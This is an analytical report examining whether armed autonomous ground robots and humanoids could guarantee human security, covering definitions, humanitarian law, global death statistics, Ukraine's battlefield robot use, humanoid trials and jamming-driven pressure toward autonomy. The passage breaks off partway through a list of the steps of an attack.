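# Whether Armed Autonomous Robots Can Guarantee Human Security Worldwide

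## Human security, armed robots and what a guarantee would require

An armed robot is a machine that carries a weapon and moves on the ground or among people. Armed robots include uncrewed ground vehicles on wheels or tracks, four-legged "robot dogs", and humanoids, whose two legs and two arms suit them to stairs, doors and tools made for people. A person steers some of these machines remotely, while software steers others and, in some designs, can also choose whom to shoot. Military officials have had high hopes for them. *Warfare* (2026), a reference article on autonomous weapons, quotes a 2005 prediction by Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command that robots would do a better job than human soldiers: "They don't get hungry. They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders."

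The most ambitious hope for armed robots is that they could keep people everywhere safe from violence, much as a good police force keeps a quiet town safe. Opponents expect more wars and new tools for dictators. Which side is right depends on facts about machines and wars, and on what "safe", "autonomous" and "guarantee" mean. People on both sides use all three words loosely.

### Security for people rather than states

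Human security is the safety of individual people, rather than states, from violence, want and other grave threats. During the Cold War, governments mostly focused on protecting the state and assumed that people inside a secure state would be secure too. In *Human Rights, Human Security and Disarmament* (2004), a journal issue from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Taylor Owen reviewed the concept's history and argued that the fall of the Berlin Wall exposed the flaw in this assumption. The nuclear balance had held, but people had kept dying from proxy wars and their remnants, hunger, disease, and abuses within their own countries. Over the previous hundred years, governments had killed far more of their own people than foreign armies had, according to the Human Security Report, a survey of global violence from the University of British Columbia.

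The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) brought the phrase "human security" into wide use. Its *Human Development Report 1994* equated security with people rather than territories, and with development rather than arms. The definition, which UNDP repeated in its *Human Development Report 2014*, covers both "safety from the constant threats of hunger, disease, crime and repression" and protection from sudden, hurtful disruptions of daily life, at home, at work or in the community.

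UNDP divided human security into seven components, and Owen's article in the UNIDIR journal lists threats to each: economic security (poverty), food security (hunger and famine), health security (injury and disease), environmental security (pollution and resource depletion), personal security (violence), political security (repression) and community security (social unrest). Weapons bear directly on at most three of these, namely personal, political and community security, and they are often what threatens political security. In 1994, UNDP advised investing in human development instead of arms.

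Human security is also summed up more briefly as freedom from fear and freedom from want, two of the four essential freedoms in Franklin D. Roosevelt's 1941 address. Both appear in the closest thing the concept has to an official definition, the UN General Assembly's *Follow-up to paragraph 143 on human security* (2012), or resolution 66/290. The General Assembly, where every UN member state has a vote, adopted it by consensus on 10 September 2012 (UN News, 2012). Member states agreed that all individuals "are entitled to freedom from fear and freedom from want". They also agreed that governments keep the primary responsibility for their citizens' survival, livelihood and dignity, and that outsiders help at a government's request.

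The UN General Assembly agreed that human security "does not entail the threat or the use of force" and is distinct from the responsibility to protect, the principle under which other countries may step in when a government fails to shield its people from mass atrocities. This doesn't stop a state from defending itself or policing its streets, but nobody can cite the agreed notion of human security as a licence to send armed machines into another country. A worldwide robot protection force would need a mandate from another source.

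### The narrow and the broad reading

Scholars who agree that security means protecting people still disagree about which threats to count. The narrow definition of human security covers violence such as war, massacres, violent crime and landmines. The broad definition adds hunger, disease, natural disasters and all forms of repression, on the grounds that hunger, disease and disasters kill far more people than war, genocide and terrorism combined.

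The Human Security Report adopted the narrow reading because other annual surveys already covered poverty and disease, and because a concept that includes both genocide and affronts to personal dignity has, in its words, "limited utility for policy analysis". A researcher who wants to know whether poverty causes violence has to measure the two separately, which is impossible if both are counted as "insecurity". The report called the broad and narrow readings complementary.

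In *Human Security* (2001), Roland Paris, then at the University of Colorado, made the objection more forcefully, judging the term "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness". His complaint was practical, since a minister with a fixed budget has to rank goals, and a concept that covers nearly every bad thing doesn't help with that. Policy results also support the narrow reading. By Owen's account in the UNIDIR journal, most of the significant policy advances made in the name of human security relied on it, including the treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the International Criminal Court.

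The best-known reply is Owen's own proposal, in *Human Security* (2004), to limit the list of threats by severity instead of by cause. The fuller version in the UNIDIR journal borrows from the Commission on Human Security, an independent body that Amartya Sen and Sadako Ogata chaired. It defines human security as protecting the "vital core" of everyone's life, roughly the minimum a person needs to survive, from grave and widespread dangers. On this view, a death in a flood counts the same as a death by gunfire. The list stays manageable because analysts draw it up region by region and include only threats that kill or could kill many people. Owen pointed out that a measure based on violence missed some 18 million deaths a year from communicable disease, by the figures of the time.

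The reply seems to answer the objection that the list of threats never ends. It answers Paris's worry about ranking less well, because a government still has to choose among threats that all pass the threshold. But if severity is measured by deaths, the number of deaths also gives a rough order of priority, with disease near the top. The choice of reading therefore greatly affects what armed robots could achieve. The narrow reading suits them better because it at least limits the job to the kinds of danger that weapons are meant to meet.

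### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. News reports often also apply the term to teleoperation, in which a distant person controls the robot through a communications link, and to AI-assisted targeting, in which software proposes or ranks targets and a person decides whether to attack.

A landmine is the crudest candidate for an autonomous weapon. After somebody buries and arms it, no one operates it, and the weight of a foot or a wheel sets it off, perhaps years later. The disagreement over whether a mine is autonomous is partly about the word "selecting". A mine qualifies if selecting only requires that the weapon's own trigger determines who dies, but not if it requires sensors and some way of distinguishing targets from everything else. Either way, a mine is the simplest example of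 what people fear about autonomy, which is that nobody checks at the moment of the attack whether the victim is a soldier or a child.

Another example is a tracked vehicle with a machine gun, which a soldier drives by video feed from a shelter several kilometres away. The soldier picks the target and fires, so this is teleoperation. If engineers add software that draws a box around each person in the picture and ranks the boxes by likely threat, it becomes AI-assisted targeting, with the soldier still deciding. If enemy jamming then cuts the link, and the engineers have programmed the gun to fire at the top-ranked box without waiting for anyone, the vehicle becomes an autonomous weapon, although it looks the same from outside.

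The third case is a humanoid robot ordered to clear a building. A commander has chosen the building and the time, and has perhaps ruled that anyone holding a weapon is a target. The person behind a door may be a fighter, a resident holding a broom, or a wounded man trying to surrender. If software decides which and the robot fires, the robot is an autonomous weapon, even though a human gave the order, because the software chose the person to shoot. If the robot stops at each door and sends a picture to an operator who must approve each shot, the case is AI-assisted targeting. If the operator controls the robot's arms through a headset, it is teleoperation again.

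Specialists often describe the same differences in terms of a loop. *Warfare* distinguishes weapons that need a person to complete each attack ("in the loop"), weapons that act partly alone while a person can always intervene ("on the loop"), and weapons that select and engage targets without a person ("out of the loop"). The article treats the difference between the last two as one of degree, and gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a set area. The gun counts as out of the loop, even though the commander can switch it off, because it both selects and engages targets once it is on.

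Some automated defences work in a similar way, such as the US Navy's Phalanx system and Israel's Iron Dome, which uses radar to find and track incoming objects. They may allow human oversight, but no human can watch and react as fast as they do. A person's involvement therefore does little to show that a human made the decision to attack. The debate over meaningful human control is about how much that person must understand and be able to change before the attack is truly a human decision.

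### The rules on whom a machine may attack

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, limits whom parties may attack and how, and it applies to robots as it does to other weapons. The people who build, order and use a weapon are responsible for following the law. Three of its rules matter most here, and the example of the building with the humanoid inside is a fair test of each.

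Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects, not civilians. It also protects fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A robot must therefore do more than recognise a uniform or a gun, because a fighter who is a lawful target becomes protected when he drops his gun and raises his hands. How often machines get this wrong is an empirical question.

Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military gain. A commander who is certain that a sniper is on the third floor may still have to hold back because a family is sheltering behind the same thin wall. The law has no formula for weighing the sniper against the family, so someone has to judge using the facts available at the time.

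Precautions are the steps attackers must take before and during an attack. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one. For a robot already inside the building, the last duty requires either a working link to someone who can stop it or software that can recognise the mistake. *Warfare* finds continuing controversy over whether machines can satisfy rules of this kind, now or ever.

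All three rules apply only in war. Most violent deaths occur outside war, where stricter human rights law governs the use of force. Police may shoot to kill only as a last resort to protect life, and belonging to a gang does not make someone a lawful target the way belonging to an enemy army does. A robot built to battlefield standards would therefore break the law on an ordinary street.

### Three claims of different strength

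Much of the argument over armed robots goes wrong because people prove that robots sometimes help and then draw a much larger conclusion. One case is enough to prove the modest claim, such as a remotely driven vehicle that holds off attackers while a family escapes, and a disaster elsewhere does not refute it.

It is harder to show that robots improve security on balance. This requires comparing the lives saved and lost everywhere the machines operate, including through indirect effects, such as a war that a government would not have started if its own soldiers had been at risk. A list of successes is not enough without a count of failures. A laboratory result showing that a machine shoots more accurately than a tired conscript is not enough either, because accuracy per shot does not predict how many shots will be fired.

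The boldest claim is that robots guarantee security for every person in every country, even against opponents who are actively looking for weaknesses. A fair reading treats this guarantee like a warranty. Violence falls to a low level everywhere and stays there, and whoever makes the guarantee finds and repairs the failures. If the claim meant that nobody would ever die by violence again, it would be too easy to refute, since no institution has achieved that.

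"Low" can be defined with a number. The UN Statistics Division's *Peace, justice and strong institutions* reports that homicide killed 5.1 people per 100,000 worldwide in 2024, with rates of 0.9 in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and 19.3 in Latin America and the Caribbean. If the whole world had the Eastern and South-Eastern Asian rate, more than four fifths of homicides would not happen. That standard is demanding but not utopian, since a very large population already lives at that rate, and armed robots had no evident part in achieving it. The world's governments have set an easier target, a significant reduction by 2030, which the UN Statistics Division interprets as at least a halving since 2015. On current trends, the reduction will be about a quarter.

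### Five conditions for a guarantee

For armed robots to guarantee human security even in the warranty sense, at least five things would have to be true.

1. **The main threats to people are ones that armed force can stop.** A rifle is no use against malaria, however well the robot aims it.

2. **The machines attack only lawful targets.** Otherwise the protector becomes one more thing to fear. Small error rates matter here because of scale. If robots worldwide opened fire a million times a year and one time in a thousand they shot the wrong person, they would shoot a thousand people wrongly every year.

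3. **Their spread does not make wars more frequent or larger.** Robots could perform perfectly in every firefight and still raise the death toll, if they made governments readier to fight or turned a border incident into a war by mistake.

4. **People trace and correct errors and abuses.** No weapon has been free of either. A promise of safety is worth something only if a wrongful killing comes to light, someone answers for it, and the fault gets fixed before it recurs.

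5. **Whoever commands the machines seeks everyone's safety.** An obedient robot is exactly as benevolent as the person giving the orders. Even a well-meaning government may arm for its own people's safety and frighten its neighbours into arming in turn, which scholars call the security dilemma.

A guarantee requires every condition on the list to be met. Success on one does not make up for failure on another, and can make the result worse. An accurate robot, for example, is more dangerous than an inaccurate one when a government bent on massacre controls it. More modest claims require less. Robots might improve security on balance even if they made some errors and some of the people controlling them did harm, provided the gains were large enough. The list may also be incomplete. For instance, it leaves out the condition that somebody would pay for machines wherever people are in danger, including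 in countries too poor to pay for clinics.

### What kills people, and what force can stop

The condition about threats is the easiest to test because the deaths have already happened and several organizations count them. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a project at Sweden's Uppsala University that tracks wars and massacres, published its totals for 2025 in *UCDP* (2026).

The worldwide number of homicides in 2024 has to be inferred. *Femicides in 2024* (2025), a joint study by the UN's crime office (UNODC) and UN Women, estimates that 83,000 women and girls were victims of homicide that year. Women made up about 20 per cent of all homicide victims, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). Together, these figures imply a total of about 415,000 homicides. Applying the global rate of 5.1 per 100,000 to a world population of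 a little over eight billion gives almost the same number.

For hunger and disease, the table uses recent estimates for young children from WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). It therefore leaves out adults who died of hunger or preventable illness, and understates deaths from these causes in the comparison.

| Cause of death | Deaths | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised violence, total | about 244,600 | 2025 | Uppsala University |
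| – conflicts involving at least one state | about 153,600 (the remainder) | 2025 | Uppsala University |
| – one-sided violence against civilians | about 76,500 | 2025 | Uppsala University |
| – fighting between non-state groups | about 14,500 | 2025 | Uppsala University |
| Intentional homicide | roughly 415,000 (inferred) | 2024 | UNODC and UN Women; UN Statistics Division |
| All causes before the age of five | about 4.9 million | 2024 | WHO |
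| – malaria, from one month to five years | roughly 440,000 (inferred) | 2024 | WHO |
| – severe acute malnutrition, direct deaths only, same ages | over 100,000 | 2024 | WHO |

Uppsala University counted 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946, and eight of them were between states. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), using the same data, ranked 2025 as the third deadliest year for war since 1989 and put the 2024 toll at 188,000. Homicide still killed about 1.7 times as many people in 2024 as organised violence did in 2025. It usually kills more people than conflict does, and for 2022, another year of heavy fighting, UNODC's *Fifty-two people lost their lives to homicide globally every hour in 2021* put the homicide toll at twice that of conflict.

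The figures are approximate. Our World in Data's *Homicides* includes terrorist killings in its definition of homicide, so adding its count to the Uppsala total may count some victims twice. Counts of civilians killed in war differ even on whether deaths rose or fell. The UN Statistics Division records a fall of 23 per cent in 2025, to 37,163 civilian deaths, whereas deaths from one-sided violence in the Uppsala University data rose by more than 400 per cent. This is probably partly because the UN figure covers only deaths that investigators have documented and leaves out another 13,165 victims whose status they could not determine. Neither problem is nearly large enough to change the order of the causes.

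The most promising use of an armed protector is against one-sided violence, in which an armed group kills people who cannot fight back. Massacres after a paramilitary force took the Sudanese city of El Fasher account for much of the 2025 total. A capable force between the killers and the residents might have saved a great many residents, and robots could in principle go where governments refuse to send soldiers. But in such cases, the obstacle has often been that nobody with the means was willing to intervene, or that the local authorities would not let them in. Robots would reduce the risk to rescuers, but someone would still have to be willing to send them and be allowed to do so.

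Armed robots are a less promising way to prevent deaths in battle. Russia's war against Ukraine alone killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62 per cent of all battle-related deaths by the Uppsala University count, even though both sides already had large armies. Armed force sometimes deters or ends wars, but it also causes the deaths in them, and adding more to one side may only shift deaths to the other. Heavy weapons and explosive munitions caused 41 per cent of civilian deaths in 2025 for which investigators could identify the cause, the largest share, according to the UN Statistics Division. A robot with a rifle cannot stop a shell. Air defences such as Iron Dome can stop some rockets, but they are not robots that move among people.

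Homicide divides in a similar way. Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa have slightly under a quarter of the world's population but almost two thirds of its homicide victims, and in Latin America gangs and organised crime are a large part of the reason. Armed patrols might reduce gang killings and those linked to organised crime, though well-armed police forces have tried and the region's homicide rate is still the highest in the world. The UN Statistics Division estimates that partners and relatives committed almost 60 per cent of the killings of women in 2024 and 11 per cent of the killings of men, together about 86,000 deaths, or one homicide in five. An armed robot could prevent those killings only by being in the house, and few people would describe living under that kind of guard as freedom from fear.

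Weapons also cannot prevent deaths from causes such as disease and malnutrition. The number of children under five who died in 2024 was more than seven times the annual number of violent deaths at all ages, counting war and homicide together. Malaria alone killed about as many young children as homicide killed people of all ages. According to the WHO, most of the under-five deaths were preventable with proven, cheap measures such as vaccines, treatment for malnutrition and skilled care at birth.

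A defender of armed robots could fairly argue that a force that ended the fighting would also prevent some of the deaths that the table attributes to disease, since children born in fragile and conflict-affected countries are nearly three times as likely to die before their fifth birthday as children elsewhere. But peace saves these children by letting nurses, medicines and food through, and somebody still has to provide those. Southern Asia accounts for a quarter of the world's child deaths, and most of the deaths there come from complications in the first month of life, which have little to do with armed conflict.

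On the broad reading of human security, then, the guarantee fails at the first condition. Even if robots never made a mistake and ended every war and murder, most of the danger would remain, and money spent on them would not be available for vaccines. Owen's severity threshold leads to the same conclusion because it selects threats by how many people they kill. On the narrow reading, the condition holds in part. Armed force can plausibly stop some massacres and some gang violence, but it is poorly suited to stopping shelling or killings within families. That falls short of a guarantee, though the benefit could still be substantial. How much of it armed robots could provide depends first on what they can physically do.

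## What armed ground robots and humanoids can do now

Most military ground robots today are low vehicles on tracks or wheels, and they mostly carry supplies. Ukraine uses them on a large scale in its war with Russia. A person steers nearly all of them through a video link, and when one carries a gun, a person decides when to fire it. Humanoids are much further behind and have so far been used only in trials and demonstrations.

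### Ground vehicles in Ukraine

Ukraine's defence ministry counted 31,769 ground-robot missions in November 2026, up from 7,511 in January, and 203,019 over the first eleven months of the year (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*). Units log each trip in the army's battlefield software and earn points that they can spend on equipment (Farrell, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, 2026). The points give units a reason to report every trip, so fuller reporting may explain part of the rise. But the number of units using ground robots also grew, from 117 in January to 230 in May (Bidochko, *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, 2026). Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 ground robots in 2025, up from 2,000 the year before, according to West Point's Modern War Institute.

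Ground robots are in demand because small attack drones have made a wide strip along the front too dangerous for trucks. Robots now carry much of the ammunition, water and batteries that soldiers used to carry on foot over the last few kilometres. They also bring out the wounded and sometimes civilians, which directly serves human security and doesn't require a gun. The Insider's *Robots in arms* describes the rescue of a 77-year-old woman who had left her village on crutches and fallen by the roadside. An aerial drone spotted her, and soldiers sent a cargo robot with "Grandma, get in!" written on it in Ukrainian.

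Combat is a minority of the robots' work in the estimates available here, but its share varies widely between them. The ministry's monthly totals don't show that share because they cover only supply and evacuation, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work*. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a whole battalion of ground robots, about 95 per cent of tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 per cent are combat, according to Bidochko. Tencore, a manufacturer that has delivered more than 4,000 vehicles, says only "a very small number" are used in combat, though more are each month, as Rozouvan reported in *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*. But Major Volodymyr Rovensky, an officer in the army's unmanned systems command, told The Insider that 47 per cent of the work is supply and evacuation, about 25 per cent is engineering, and the rest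 is combat and "special objectives". That would leave up to about 28 per cent for combat. Part of the gap may come from the unspecified special tasks, and part from comparing one brigade with the whole army.

The best-known fighting robot is a Droid TW 12.7, a machine-gun vehicle from the Ukrainian company DevDroid. In the summer of 2025 it guarded a village crossroads for 45 days against repeated Russian attempts to get through. An operator about 10 kilometres away controlled it remotely throughout, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). Aerial drones watched the area, and when they confirmed a threat, the operator received a signal and opened fire.

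The army outlet ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025) reported that the Russians never took the position and that the defenders lost nobody. Both claims come from the unit's own side. According to the commander's account in The Insider, the crew drove the robot out each morning and brought it back each evening during the 45 days, so either something else covered the crossroads at night or nobody attacked then. Still, for weeks, one cheap vehicle did a job that would otherwise have needed infantry under fire.

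Robots have also attacked enemy positions. In February 2026, a Ukrainian regiment sent robotic vehicles, some armed with guns and others packed with hundreds of kilograms of explosives, against positions near Kupiansk held by ten Russian soldiers. Ukrainian units could then occupy the ground. In April, President Volodymyr Zelensky reported that, for the first time, aerial and ground robots had captured a position without infantry, taking prisoners.

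A larger assault near Lyman in November 2026 went worse. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relays a Russian count of 28 vehicles: two with automatic grenade launchers, 18 with two anti-tank launchers each, and eight carrying explosives to detonate on arrival. The Russian sources claimed that their side had repelled the assault. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) agreed that Russian drones had won but thought the next 28 robots might get through.

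UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* puts the number of such assault missions in the dozens and describes the vehicles as remotely operated. Some have software that helps the operator. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports that DevDroid has added thermal and other cameras with AI that picks out people and movement at longer range. In July 2026, an uncrewed boat landed a robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, and the robot's machine gun also had AI-assisted targeting. Bidochko found that most so-called autonomous systems only follow a preset path or steer around simple obstacles. The head of the manufacturer Ark Robotics estimates that at most 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous.

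Drones, mines and mud stop many of these vehicles. A Ukrainian officer cited by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions they fail to reach their destination four times out of five. Near Pokrovsk, supply vehicles survived an average of two trips. Ukrainian forces lost six robots trying to recover a wounded soldier who was trapped for 33 days, before a seventh carried him out. Armies accept such losses because nobody is aboard and ammunition can usually wait for the next vehicle. Robots with this record would be of limited use for protecting people under attack, who often can't wait.

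Russia has at least 32 models of ground robot and has used at least 20 of them in combat, but it runs far fewer missions than Ukraine. Even basic figures about its fleet are disputed. By April 2026, websites that count only losses visible in photographs and videos had found 71 Russian and 207 Ukrainian ground robots destroyed or disabled. Vivdych's *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* reports a Ukrainian tally of more than 4,000 claimed hits on Russian robots in 2026 alone, while the General Staff lists only 3,213 since 2022. Wartime claims about how well robots perform also warrant caution.

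### Humanoids in trials and demonstrations

Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear trenches and buildings, which the Lowy Institute says machines cannot do. Makers of humanoids hope their robots will be able to do this work.

Foundation, a San Francisco company, sent two of its Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine in February 2026. The MK-1 is about 1.75 metres tall and weighs about 80 kilograms. eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* (2026) describes their task as reconnaissance, while Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots*, drawing on a CNBC report, describes mostly supply work in dangerous areas. They seem to have done both, including mapping the insides of buildings. It is unclear how much of their movement a person steered. Foundation had not yet begun testing them with weapons.

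The trial showed that the MK-1 could carry only about 20 kilograms, was not waterproof, and had too little battery life for large-scale use. Sankaet Pathak, Foundation's chief executive, said the tests had shown the robots' potential for supply tasks, but his company sells the robots and the trial involved only two of them.

Pathak expects to start testing the robots with weapons as early as 2027, according to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*. The long-term aim is a robot that can use "any kind of weapon that a human can". For now, Foundation and the Pentagon say a person must authorise any lethal decision. That requirement does not settle whether the operator would control the whole robot or only approve its shots.

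Foundation, a start-up, aims to build thousands of humanoids a year starting in 2026 and up to 50,000 units by 2027. Pathak also wants them in US military service, and if necessary in front-line conflict zones, within 12 to 18 months. The $24 million in US government research contracts, which cover inspection, supply and weapons-related tasks, is firmer evidence of military interest than these targets.

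China has a much larger robot industry, with about 95 per cent of global humanoid shipments in 2025. Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, academic studies, patents and other documents to find out what the military wants from that industry (*From dance floor to war*, published by AsiaOne, 2026). The most concrete plan comes from an August 2025 paper by researchers at a test centre of the National University of Defence Technology, the Chinese military's leading research institution. They modelled an attack in which six robots, which could be humanoids, robot dogs or uncrewed vehicles, split into two assault teams and work with human soldiers to clear an enemy-held building floor by floor and room by room.

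The paper modelled equipment that the researchers thought might exist in five to ten years, so it is not evidence that such robots work. It also did not specify the robots' weapons, their rules for opening fire, or what they would do if they met a civilian. An article in the Chinese military's newspaper in July 2025 discussed authorising robots to shoot a living target after a human had verified it.

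Reuters found no evidence that China has put an armed humanoid into an operational unit. The documents it reviewed show that Chinese military institutions are testing humanoids against battlefield requirements and buying robots and training technology, and that both efforts sped up in 2025 and 2026.

The newest Chinese machine is a humanoid from NORINCO, a state-owned arms company. On 3 December 2026, Chinese state television showed it crawling, placing a dummy demolition charge and guiding three four-legged robots, as Noude reported in *La Chine dévoile un robot soldat humanoïde qui dirige des chiens-robots* (2026). It wore a helmet and body armour, and developers have built prototypes for engineering, chemical defence and reconnaissance, according to 박 (2026), in *포복하고 늑대로봇과 협업"...中, 휴머노이드 병사 공개*. Whether any combat unit has received one is unknown.

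The footage came from a weapons test range just before an air show, and viewers can't tell from it whether software or an off-camera operator was in control. NORINCO's earlier Fuxi humanoid suggests it was an operator. *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes a person controlling Fuxi's movements remotely in real time, for reconnaissance, patrols and hazardous work.

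The US Army held a competition, xTechHumanoid, to find out what private companies can already do. It wanted robots for roles including reconnaissance, clearing obstacles, and attack and defence in cities. The army received 103 proposals and chose ten finalists, nine of which demonstrated their technology at a Marine base in Quantico, Virginia, on 9 and 10 September 2026, according to 商傳媒's *美國陸軍機器人競賽評選贏家 推進人形科技軍事探索* (2026).

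Of the five winners, only the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition entered a whole humanoid. InternetUA's *Військові США обрали найкращих бойових роботів-гуманоїдів* (2026) describes the robot as having shock-resistant motors, ballistic protection, and a mix of AI and human control. Two other winners supply power systems, one makes touch sensors for fingertips, and one writes software that turns a commander's intent into robot actions. The army's follow-up work will deal with power and energy limits. The prizes for batteries and generators suggest that the army is probably not close to fielding humanoid soldiers. Terrill (2026), in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*, likewise judged that mass production was still a long way off.

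### The physical limits

Battery life limits every ground robot. A Ukrainian army spokesperson told Washington Technology that "there is never enough of it," and crews fit larger batteries or carry two to four per vehicle. A tracked vehicle can save power by standing still. The Plyushch, a Ukrainian tracked scout, can lie in wait and watch enemy movements for four days. A humanoid generally uses power just to stay on its feet, which makes it badly suited to guard duty. Foundation says the battery of its next model, the Phantom 2, has a capacity of three kilowatt-hours. If the robot drew 500 watts on average, an assumption rather than a published figure, it would run for six hours.

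Experts disagree most about how far balance still limits humanoids. In August 2026 the humanoid Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. In *China is exploring humanoid robots for war*, the robotics researcher Kartikeya Walia (2026) pointed out that such a sprint requires balance corrections within milliseconds, and argued that the mechanical problems of humanoids are now "largely solved". But rubble, unlike a flat, dry running track, shifts underfoot. Reuters found humanoids still unreliable outside controlled demonstrations, and Aaron Johnson, a mechanical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told the agency that battlefields challenge robots in unpredictable ways.

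A humanoid also has more parts that can fail. The Phantom MK-1 has about 20 motors, and each has to work reliably. If every motor had a 99 per cent chance of lasting through a mission, all 20 would last only about 82 per cent of the time. Vehicles can often keep working when damaged. The one that rescued the trapped soldier hit a mine and drove another 37 kilometres on a damaged wheel. Foundation claims that the Phantom 2 will withstand much harder falls than the MK-1, which would help it survive a stumble but not necessarily avoid one. Craters, clay and undergrowth stop many vehicles too, and one that works in a town may fail in dense woodland.

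Water and dust are a more ordinary problem and probably easier to solve. A robot that isn't waterproof is of little use in a Ukrainian autumn. Foundation says the Phantom 2 is sealed against water and dust. The camera also has to stay clear, because the operator or the software relies on it. During one winter evacuation, wounded soldiers riding on a ground vehicle had to wipe mud and ice off its camera.

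The weight a robot can carry limits what it can do. Ukrainian ground vehicles haul 200 to 300 kilograms, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people*. The MK-1 can carry only about 20 kilograms, and a rifle, ammunition, armour and a spare battery would all have to fit within that limit. Foundation promises about 80 kilograms for the Phantom 2. Armour is a difficult choice even for vehicles, because it adds weight, cost and heat, and enemy drones can detect the heat with thermal cameras. Ukraine has mostly chosen light vehicles that it can replace quickly.

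Cost makes that choice possible. A Ukrainian ground vehicle costs $10,000 to $30,000 and a Phantom humanoid about $150,000, so one Phantom costs as much as five to fifteen vehicles. Even the most expensive vehicle, with the smallest of those loads, carries 50 times as much per dollar as the Phantom. An army can afford to lose a $20,000 machine after a few trips, but it would have to think harder about losing a $150,000 one.

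Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told Reuters that four-legged, tracked or wheeled robots would generally be cheaper and easier to deploy at scale for simple reconnaissance and supply. Humanoids are therefore worth their price mainly where a robot needs arms and legs, such as in stairwells, in tunnels and inside ships. That could change if mass production lowers the price, which China's commercial industry may well achieve before any army does.

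### How jamming pushes designers towards autonomy

A remotely driven robot needs a working link to its operator. Jamming transmits noise on the same frequency as the signal, so that commands stop reaching the robot or its video stops reaching the operator. Hills, ruins and distance can also break the link. Many early Ukrainian vehicles were designed for a control range of two to five kilometres, Bidochko reported, but supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through the danger zone. The vehicles rarely exceed 15 kilometres an hour, so a mission can require hours of unbroken control, and one evacuation near Pokrovsk took twelve hours.

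Every substitute for ordinary radio has a weakness. Starlink satellite terminals work over long distances, but they often can't upload enough data for continuous video from a combat robot, and Russia has had dedicated equipment to jam them since mid-2026. Jammers can't affect fibre-optic cables, but the cables can break. Relay drones extend the range, but the enemy can shoot them down.

After unregistered Starlink terminals in Ukraine stopped working in February 2026, most Russian units went back to radio, and their robots regularly lost the signal in low-lying ground. Some operators had to stay close to their machines, even though the robots are meant to keep people away from danger.

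Ground robots are harder to jam than aerial drones, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*. A ground robot that loses its link can also stop, but it then sits in a crater or on an open road until an enemy drone finds it.

Designers respond by moving tasks from the operator to the machine. Bidochko lists the current priorities as navigating without GPS, recognising hazards and possible threats, and continuing or returning when the link fails. *Harnessing Ukraines Drone Innovations to Advance* (KSE Institute, Kyiv School of Economics, 2025) also reports that enemy electronic warfare is speeding up demand for new technology, including navigation that compares camera images with the terrain. A supply robot can become largely autonomous in this way without making any decisions about killing.

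Losing the link is a different problem for an armed robot, which then can't fire unless its software is allowed to do so by itself. If the Droid at the crossroads lost its link just as an assault began, when an enemy would most want to jam it, the attackers could walk past. Better navigation wouldn't help, because the robot would already be where it needed to be. A side that forbids autonomous fire therefore gives its enemy an easy way to stop its robots from firing, which puts pressure on commanders to lift the ban.

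Ukrainian companies build small modules that recognise targets and fit onto different machines, including gun turrets on ground vehicles, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Each module has a chip, software and sometimes a camera. Letting such a turret fire without an operator's approval may therefore require little new hardware, though this does not show whether the software would choose targets well.

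Jamming does not make that change inevitable. Approving a shot takes far less data than driving the robot remotely, since the robot could send one still picture and wait for a yes or no instead of streaming video for hours. More autonomy in driving could therefore help keep a person in charge of firing when the link is too weak for steering. It would not help if the link failed completely, so somebody would have to decide in advance whether the robot could still fire.

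Armies are also short of operators. Each additional robot now generally needs another trained person, so armies want software that lets one person supervise several machines. Someone supervising more machines is likely to give less attention to each shot.

Ukrainian officials insist that soldiers will stay involved in decisions to kill. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Washington Technology that officials are reluctant to leave those decisions to ground robots because people, including children and the elderly, still live where the army fights. Kryzhanivska said that letting robots decide to kill there would be "a very dangerous development".

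## How reliably a machine can tell a fighter from a civilian

For armed robots to guarantee anyone's safety, they must attack only lawful targets. Nobody has published figures on how often an armed ground robot picks the wrong person, since people still pick nearly all the targets. The available evidence comes from small attack drones, air-defence missiles, and software that helps officers choose targets for aircraft and missiles. A person approved most of these systems' attacks, so the records mainly show how people and software perform together, not how a machine would perform alone.

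### The steps of an attack

Suppose a tracked robot with a machine gun guards a road into a town and may fire without human approval. Each attack has seven steps, and each step tends to fail in a different way.

1. Sense: cameras, thermal imagers and microphones collect data. The typical error is a gap in the data, because of fog, mud on the lens or a wall in the way.
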